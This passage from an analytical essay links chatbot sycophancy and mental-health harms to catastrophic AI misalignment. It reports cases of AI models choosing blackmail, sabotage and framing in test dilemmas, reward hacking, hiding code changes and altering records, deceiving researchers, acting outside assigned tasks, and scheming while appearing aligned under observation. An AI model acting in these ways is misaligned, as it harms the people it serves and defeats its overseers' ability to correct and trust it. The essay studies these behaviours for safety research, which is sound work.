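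The wider improvement matters more to the case for complementarity than the halved rate does. If training on relationship conversations also makes a model franker about money or careers, the training has changed something more general than its relationship advice. But Opus 4.7 differed from its predecessor in many other ways, and Anthropic did not train a version without the relationship conversations. All these conversations were also requests for advice, and a model could give franker advice but still cheat on a programming task.

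### Can lessons in giving advice prevent blackmail?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training can carry over that far. Earlier Claude models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model running a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Other dilemmas give it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the bad option in 22% of trials, averaged over three such tests.

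The researchers gave separate copies of the model different training. (A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one.)

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas much like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with careful ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
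| A larger set with careful reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Showing the model thousands of near copies of the test, all with the right choice, helped surprisingly little. It learned much more when the examples also explained the choice. In the advice conversations, a user wanted to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model helped the user think it through. The model had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own, but these conversations worked as well as the largest set of near copies and used one twenty-eighth as much text.

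The training depended on the quality of the advice, which Claude had rewritten to fit the company's constitution as closely as possible. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader set of alignment tests. Training on near copies of the dilemmas did not improve results on those tests.

This is the best direct evidence that the two kinds of safety work can complement each other. Training a model to give thoughtful advice to people tempted to do wrong, which is an everyday task, made it far less likely to blackmail people. But the same training could help with both kinds of problem even if they have different causes. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They think that in an unfamiliar situation,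 the model fell back on what it had learned about AI from its original training text, including science fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This explanation doesn't involve a reward for pleasing users, and the researchers did not report whether the advice training made the model less sycophantic.

They also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. Hacker-Opus became dangerous through that kind of training. A lab could therefore teach a model good ethics and then undo some of the benefit with badly designed programming tasks.

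### How far does alignment training carry over?

OpenAI had a less encouraging result with a related method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment on three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on documents about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

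The documents affected the models' answers to multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the stories. In more realistic conversations, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs and the one that had read about badly behaved AIs mostly did equally well. On tasks where the models acted on their own, all three models had about the same average score. In one set of conversations about human well-being, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs did better than the one that had read about well-behaved ones.

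Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that stories about admirable AIs helped and that the benefit lasted through further training. Differences between the two experiments could explain the conflicting results. Anthropic's documents covered Claude's character and the reasons for its choices, and Anthropic's later training included safety. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. The disagreement is still a reason not to assume that a good lesson in one setting will apply in another.

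Anthropic's interpretability team shares that caution. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had reported a similar pattern in July. It had largely dealt with blackmail on the original test, but a broader search found agents altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabelling transcripts. A lab that halves flattery should therefore not assume it has reduced any other form of misalignment unless it has measured that too.

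### The argument from chatbot-induced psychosis

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, use delusions among chatbot users as evidence about alignment. They don't argue that because AI does some harm now it will do more later. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, written in August 2025 to accompany their book on extinction, the argument has three steps:

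- A chatbot can explain that flattering someone on the edge of psychosis is harmful, and can describe how to avoid it.
- In long conversations it does so anyway, telling people that they are brilliant and on the verge of a great discovery.
- It continues for months while its developers, embarrassed by the press, try to make it stop.

They conclude that training gives a model "brittle proxies" instead of the goals its developers intend. These proxies match the intended goals in familiar situations but differ from them in others. A superintelligent system would be able to pursue its proxies regardless of what people wanted.

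Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on what the chatbot did, not on how many people it harmed. Some people object that many of ChatGPT's users would have become ill without it, since about 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some time in their lives. This common objection misses the point. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a hypothetical man called John, who agrees that flattery makes psychosis worse and then flatters his vulnerable friends. They say nobody should give John great power, even if all his friends would have become ill anyway.

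The third step is much weaker. After the April 2025 rollback, the flattery persisted partly because OpenAI did not want to lose recent gains in mathematics and coding by returning to an older version. When the company trained against flattery, the rate of flattery on its own test fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5.

The flattery was also close to what OpenAI had rewarded, since the company had trained the model on users' approval. It is therefore better evidence that developers get what they train for, and can choose the wrong thing, than that they don't get what they train for. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the difference hardly matters to the victims, and that nobody knows how to write a reward that captures what people want. But a bad reward is easier to fix than goals unrelated to any reward, since a developer who notices the mistake can change the reward.

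The gap between what a chatbot can explain and what it does can arise without a hidden goal. When Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, took ChatGPT's claims to a second chatbot, it quickly recognised them as baseless. New York Times reporters later found that the second chatbot could be drawn into the same kind of delusion. Both models judged well early in a conversation but badly later on. Anthropic's stress test relies on a similar effect, in which a model that has already written flattering replies tends to keep writing them. A tendency to stay consistent with earlier replies would produce this pattern. This reliability fault would still be dangerous in a system that works alone for weeks, but it does not show what goals the system has.

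Yudkowsky and Soares also predicted that labs would eventually reduce the problem by suppressing its symptoms, while its cause produced new ones. By late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were handling a simulated delusional user safely. That result can't settle the dispute, because people who think the labs have fixed the cause would have predicted it too. The two views differ on what happens in situations the labs did not train for, and there the evidence is mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained on near copies of the blackmail dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Those later models had broader training and improved in a wider range of situations, but severe misbehaviour still occurred in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents.

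Even if labs fixed flattery, that would be limited reassurance about the misalignment that safety researchers fear. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by a writer with a favourable view of current models' alignment, treats faults that developers can easily detect and train away as the easy version of the problem. Flattery is mostly in this category, because a grader can recognise it by reading a reply. A scheming model that behaved well whenever it was observed would pass every such test. Chatbot-induced psychosis is therefore good evidence that labs can release models with serious faults and be slow to fix them, but it is little evidence about whether a superintelligent system would have goals of its own.

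### Which catastrophic risks share a mechanism with everyday harm?

Of the forms of misalignment that safety researchers fear, sycophancy most resembles cheating to satisfy a grader. In both cases, training rewards something easier to measure than what the developers want, such as a user's approval or a passed test. Better rewards could help with both problems, and so could research on detecting when a model is pursuing the score instead of the intended goal. But a lab would still have to fix its user ratings and its programming tasks separately, because fixing one doesn't make the other harder to exploit.

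Scheming is much less closely connected to sycophancy. A schemer might flatter people to gain their trust, but it might equally be blunt and honest until it had an opportunity to act. Teaching a model to disagree with users would not reveal whether it was scheming. Hacker-Opus, the most dangerous product of reward hacking described here, showed no sign of planning beyond its current task.

Harmful manipulation falls between sycophancy and the misalignment that safety researchers fear. A sycophantic chatbot follows its user's beliefs, while a manipulative one leads the user towards someone else's aims. Both need some of the same skills, including a sense of what a person would like to hear. Reducing sycophancy may make a chatbot less effective at winning people's trust, but the people running an influence campaign can still instruct a frank, honest-sounding model to spread false stories.

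Weapons misuse has the least to do with sycophancy. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen supplies the harmful aim, and the danger depends on what the model knows and whether it refuses. Training the model to stop praising bad poems changes neither its knowledge nor its refusals. There are two small exceptions. A model that gives in when users push back may also give in to someone who argues persistently for dangerous instructions, though Anthropic's guidance study did not test this. And Hacker-Opus gave advice on biological weapons because a grader would reward it, so approval-seeking can also weaken a model's protections against misuse.

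Everyday harms divide in the same way. Someone who asks a chatbot to track a former partner or undress a stranger in a photograph is misusing it, as the terrorist is, and the model has to recognise the purpose and refuse. Harassment therefore resembles weapons misuse more than it resembles flattery, which is closer to a model attacking a server to improve its score. A lab that wanted its teams to learn from each other could group together the people who study misuse, regardless of the number of victims, and do the same for those who study what training rewards.

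## Which methods and offices now serve both kinds of work?

On December 27, 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI was looking for a Head of Preparedness, a post that seemed to make one person responsible for both mental health and hacking. He explained that 2025 had given "a preview" of how models could affect people's mental health and that models were beginning to find critical security flaws, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’*.

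The job was narrower than Altman's remark about mental health suggested. OpenAI's listing put the new head in charge of its framework for capabilities "that create new risks of severe harm", and the company's threshold for severe harm excludes most of the harm a chatbot can do to individual users. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, for the post. In The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, he warns of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm", which is much closer to the framework's focus than to Altman's remark.

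It is unclear what became of the post. Its earlier holders did not stay long. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to other research in July 2024, and his successor later stepped down. When OpenAI denied in August 2026 that it had disbanded the Preparedness team, its statement to Constantin mentioned neither Scandinaro nor mental health.

According to Paoli (2025), in *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products*, Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, was already leading the mental-health initiative when Altman advertised the job, and it had been her first task under him. An executive who controls a product can change it without first persuading another department. But she probably also has to answer for how many people use it, and popularity with users had decided the release of HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

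### When did emotional reliance become a routine test?

OpenAI published its first benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health on October 27, 2025, in an addendum comparing the August version of GPT-5 with the October update. By the release of GPT-5.1 the following month, both were among the standard tests OpenAI runs before a launch.

Anthropic had been measuring sycophancy since 2022, and in December 2025 it also published results for multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm (a turn is one message and the reply to it). *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, by Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, compares Anthropic's methods with OpenAI's. OpenAI showed how its models' replies changed as a conversation grew to 40 turns. The August version of GPT-5 got worse as the conversation lengthened, while the October version stayed fairly stable. Anthropic's conversations apparently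 ran to 15 turns, and it published only overall rates, which would not show whether a model's replies got worse during a conversation.

Some tests have spread from one lab to another. OpenAI made HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that anyone may use to test chatbots. According to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), it now appears in safety reports from Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. For that paper, clinicians picked out the 610 conversations that concern mental health, and researchers ran 20 models on them. The leading models were statistically tied, so the test may no longer help much in choosing between them.

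*HealthBench-Psych* does not include Google in its list of companies. But in 2026, Google DeepMind gave special access for a mental-health evaluation to Transluce, an independent organisation that studies how AI systems behave. This let Transluce compare the Gemini app with the version that software developers use. OpenAI and Anthropic went further by also supplying anonymised data on how real users talk to their chatbots about mental health.

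### Can behaviour now stop a launch?

A lab can run a test routinely without letting a poor result block a launch. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 despite worse results in some conversations about suicide and self-harm.

By contrast, OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and did things outside its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

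These are all faults of behaviour, and nobody reported that the model had crossed a new threshold for weapons or hacking. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI has kept its 2025 promise to block launches over behaviour, at least for some kinds.

This case is much weaker evidence about sycophancy or emotional reliance. OpenAI expected the model's main advantage to be handling tasks without human help, and a model that opens apps without permission is a poor product for that purpose. Safety staff and salespeople would both have had reasons to hold it back. A flattering chatbot puts their goals in conflict, because users may prefer it. To learn whether everyday harm can stop a launch, we would need to see OpenAI hold back a model that, like HH, users love but testers distrust.

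OpenAI also gave up fairly little by waiting. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before. It published a safety report for another model in the 6.1 series, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation.

### Detecting dangerous users and distressed ones

OpenAI's usage policies forbid harassment, threats, violence and weapons development, and the company looks for violations with one system of detection and review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how it works:

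1. Automatic tools scan what users write and do. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, and hash matching, which recognises copies of known files.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context, including any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour, and decides whether to dismiss it, act on it or pass it on.
3. Staff investigate the few most serious cases using structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
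4. OpenAI can close the account and any others the person holds. If someone else is in imminent and credible danger, it tells the police.

The third step already draws on both kinds of expertise. OpenAI keeps its criteria for calling the police flexible because people planning violence do not always mention a target, a method and a time. A psychiatrist may be better than a weapons specialist at judging whether a threat is serious.

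The last step, closing an account, may stop someone from harassing a former partner, but it doesn't help a person who is thinking about suicide. For users in distress, OpenAI changes who receives the warning. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the company may notify the parent of signs of acute distress, sharing only what the parent needs to know to keep the child safe. In April 2026 it was preparing a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact.

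### How safety summaries carry a warning forward

Some messages look harmless until they are read alongside earlier ones. Morrin and colleagues describe a test in which a user mentioned losing a job and asked for a list of tall bridges in the same message. GPT-5, instructed to act as a therapist, supplied the list. The warning sign is harder to notice when the user mentions the job on Monday and asks about bridges in a new conversation on Thursday.

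*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes safety summaries, which OpenAI designed to carry safety-related context from one conversation to another. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about an earlier conversation. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time and uses it in a later one only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT may then refuse to give dangerous details, try to calm the situation, or suggest safer alternatives. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to write a note, how much earlier context to consider, and how long it should count.

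OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to pay more attention to warning signs within a single conversation. It reports these improvements in safe responses on tests that it had designed to be difficult:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These figures are hard to interpret without the starting points. If a 50% improvement means 1.5 times as many safe replies, the model could have gone from 40% safe replies to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. It would still fail 40 of every 100 difficult tests in the first case and 10 in the second.

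The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, over more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower score matters because a mistake in a note can affect conversations that the user thinks are unrelated. For example, someone who was writing a crime novel on Monday might get oddly cautious answers all week. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in how much people liked ordinary replies with and without the notes, but an average over everyday chats could easily miss a few users who got worse answers.

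OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and hacking. They would suit these areas because, for example, someone who wants a pathogen could ask about growing it in one conversation and about spreading it in another. If OpenAI goes ahead, this would be an unusually clear case of a tool that a lab built for everyday harm helping to prevent catastrophe. The tool has always covered harm to others as well as people who are themselves at risk.

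Attackers would be harder to follow across conversations than people in distress, though. A suicidal person usually has no reason to keep their conversations from being linked, while a careful attacker can open a second account or use another company's model. The notes might catch careless attackers but miss the most capable ones. Biologists also routinely ask about pathogens for legitimate reasons, so the system would need to record more than an interest in the subject.

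### Simulated users and automatic red-teaming

Red-teaming by hand is slow and expensive, so labs have automated much of it. According to Morrin and colleagues, Anthropic's Petri tool searches for ways a model fails, and its Bloom tool measures those failures. Neither tool is limited to one subject. A tester can describe a failure, such as helping a user hide from doctors or lying about a programming task, then have one model try to provoke it and another judge the result.

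To test how a chatbot handles mental health, testers have another model play the user. They give that model a description of a person, including any illness, the person's circumstances and what the person wants from the chatbot. After a set number of turns, a judge model scores the chatbot against written criteria. People check some of the scores, since the judge model may miss the same signs as the chatbot.

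SIM-VAIL, a test that Morrin and colleagues describe, pairs each of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or insecure attachment, with each of six things a simulated user might want, such as support for a belief or encouragement to take a risk. This produces 30 scenarios of up to ten turns each. GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026) reports on an audit of 810 conversations in which chatbots frequently amplified users' vulnerabilities. The audit probably used SIM-VAIL, because running 30 scenarios three times on each of nine chatbots would produce 810 conversations.

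Transluce's evaluation, published in August 2026, was much larger. It ran 157 simulated users against 77 versions of models released since May 2024, producing more than 50,000 conversations that averaged about 20 messages each. More than 30 clinical experts helped define 14 behaviours to look for. The effects on people in crisis are well understood for half of these behaviours and less clear for the rest.

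GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of Transluce's simulated conversations. The newest models did so in 2% to 36%, and recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. Transluce gave every model the same simulated users, so we can be fairly confident that the difference comes from the models. However, the older models were available only through the developer interface, so they may have behaved differently in the apps most people used.

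The remaining faults tend to appear when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models will still help with creative writing when the details suggest that the piece is about the user's own suicide, and a few still help with farewell notes. A filter that blocks instructions would not catch a farewell letter. Overall, models were no safer in the consumer apps than in the developer versions, apart from the apps' banners listing sources of help.

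### What does MentalHealthBench add?

*Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, September 23, 2026) presents an open benchmark meant to cover the whole range of mental health conversations, from everyday stress to emergencies. OpenAI thought that too many tests covered only emergencies. Most people who talk to a chatbot about mental health are dealing with a difficult relationship, everyday stress or worry about someone else, and a model that handles emergencies perfectly can still give them bad advice.

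More than 80 licensed mental-health experts from 22 countries helped to build OpenAI's mental-health conversation benchmark, MentalHealthBench, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026). It contains 1,215 artificial conversations in 19 languages, and its simulated users include teenagers, adults and carers. Some are in an emergency, some are at high risk, and others have less urgent problems. The experts wrote 5,262 weighted criteria for judging the replies.

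Weights let a grader treat some mistakes as worse than others. Suppose a reply earns six points for asking whether the user is safe, three for mentioning a crisis line and one for a warm tone. A reply that is only warm gets one point out of ten, but it would get a third of the points if all three counted equally.

The experts' role is larger here than on OpenAI's well-being council, which can only advise. Once a clinician's judgement is part of a public test, it affects every score, and outsiders can use the test to check both OpenAI's models and its competitors'. But OpenAI still decides how a low score affects a launch. Publishing the test also makes it easier for labs to train on similar conversations, and if they do, a high score would be weaker evidence of how a model treats real people.

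### Why outside tests disagree

Other tests published in 2026 came to very different conclusions. *K-Bench* (2026) covers domestic violence and substance misuse as well as suicide and self-harm, and lets the danger emerge gradually. It compared its simulated patients with real conversations between people and AI, and concluded that current models could do "remarkably well". A month later, Scale AI's DistressBench found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google failed to direct users to help in 35% of test conversations, according to *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026).

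| Test | Length of conversation | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL | Up to 10 turns | Chatbots often amplify vulnerabilities, if this is the audit GMJ News reported |
| Transluce | About 20 messages on average | Large improvement, with gaps in creative writing and roleplay |
| *K-Bench* | Up to 20 turns | Current models can do very well |
| DistressBench | Several turns in many cases | No referral to help in 35% of conversations |

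Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports that the chatbots in DistressBench were good at spotting distress, but in longer conversations they tended to offer sympathy where they should have suggested a suicide hotline or another service. Such a reply fails a test of referrals but could pass a test of whether the model encouraged suicide or confirmed a delusion, and both results can be correct. A test that uses the developer interface would also miss the banners that consumer apps display, so it could make a product look worse than it is.

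A lab should choose its test before seeing the results, because if it looked through all four, it could find support for almost any launch.

### Harm that builds over weeks

Morrin and colleagues, most of whom are psychiatrists or other clinical researchers, think the usual tests measure the wrong thing. Many score only the final reply, and newer ones often stop after five turns, while a harmful spiral can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. They compare such testing to an alcohol programme that treats only people who are already jaundiced.

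The Psychosis-bench benchmark runs 12-turn conversations and scores each reply from 0, for bringing the user back to reality, to 2, for amplifying a delusion. Scoring every reply can catch harm that the last one doesn't show. Suppose one chatbot scores 2 on turns 4 to 11 and 0 on the others, including the last, when it recommends a doctor. A second chatbot scores 0 throughout. Their last replies look equally good, but the first chatbot averages 1.33 over the whole conversation and the second averages 0.

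Even 12 turns is very short compared with the conversations in the worst cases. Adam Raine exchanged more than 3,000 messages with ChatGPT about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. Morrin and colleagues suggest comparing short tests with much longer conversations to see whether a good result after five or ten turns predicts a good result after hundreds. OpenAI's 40-turn results and *K-Bench* suggest that newer models hold up better than older ones in moderately long conversations, but neither can show what happens over months.

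Longer transcripts would still leave out the user's state of mind. Two people can write similar messages while one is calm and the other is close to a crisis, and Morrin and colleagues point out that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Testing for weapons is different because an expert can read a model's answer about a laboratory procedure and judge whether it would work, without knowing anything about the person who asked.

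One proposal is to ask volunteers after each conversation how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, and how strongly they want to keep talking. Researchers could also track their sleep. For serious harm, clinicians would report suspected cases, and patients could agree to donate their transcripts and have them linked to records of hospital admissions and self-harm. Collecting this data would begin to show how much harm a chatbot adds, and would require strict privacy rules because psychiatric records linked to private chats are extremely sensitive.

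### Should a chatbot end the conversation?

A lab can refuse a request for help with a weapon without doing anything further. In May 2026, *The Other Half of AI Safety* demanded hard stops for users in crisis too. A hard stop is easier to test than an instruction to be careful, and it does not weaken over a long conversation, as OpenAI admits its safeguards can.

The usual objection to a hard stop is that it would cut off too many people who are in no danger. Weapons filters have this problem to a much greater degree. Suppose 100 of ChatGPT's billion weekly users want to build a biological weapon, and a filter stops all of them along with one in every 100,000 other users. About 10,000 innocent people would be stopped, or 99% of everyone the filter stops. The lab could still defend the filter, because a single attacker could kill thousands of people, which is far worse than a student losing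 an afternoon to a needless refusal.

Suppose a second filter looks for suicidal planning. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, about 1.5 million of the billion users show signs of it in a given week. If the filter finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else, it flags about 2.35 million people, 57% of whom are at risk. Its flags are right far more often than the weapons filter's, but ending the conversation is harder to defend. The million people flagged by mistake include some who are grieving or worried about a friend, and ending the conversation could harm those who are at risk.

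Morrin and colleagues compare a hard stop, in which the chatbot ends the conversation, to a psychotherapist who walks out when the conversation gets difficult. Patients whose therapy ends early tend to do worse. People who call crisis lines often improve during the call, and a lost connection can interrupt that. The researchers accept that this evidence is indirect. Patients may leave therapy because they are already getting worse, and a trained counsellor is more helpful than a chatbot that has started to agree that life is hopeless. If the chatbot is doing harm, continuing the conversation can hurt the user too.

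A lab can resolve much of the disagreement by treating refusing information and ending contact as separate decisions. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe part of a request and continue where it safely can. ChatGPT can be as strict about suicide methods as it is about pathogens, and still ask whether the person is alone and help them reach someone. The rule for information about weapons applies almost unchanged to information about suicide methods.

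It doesn't transfer to delusions and emotional reliance, where there may be no dangerous fact to withhold and the conversation itself causes the harm. Limiting the length of conversations might work better there. Microsoft temporarily capped conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023, after finding that long ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone. Because such a cap applies whatever the user has said, it doesn't punish anyone for admitting to a suicidal thought. Starting a new conversation would also clear away the chatbot's earlier bad replies, while a safety summary could preserve the warning.

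Someone who depends on a chatbot for company might still feel abandoned when the limit ends a conversation. Morrin and colleagues suggest supervised experiments that compare ways of ending a conversation and track what happens to the users afterward.
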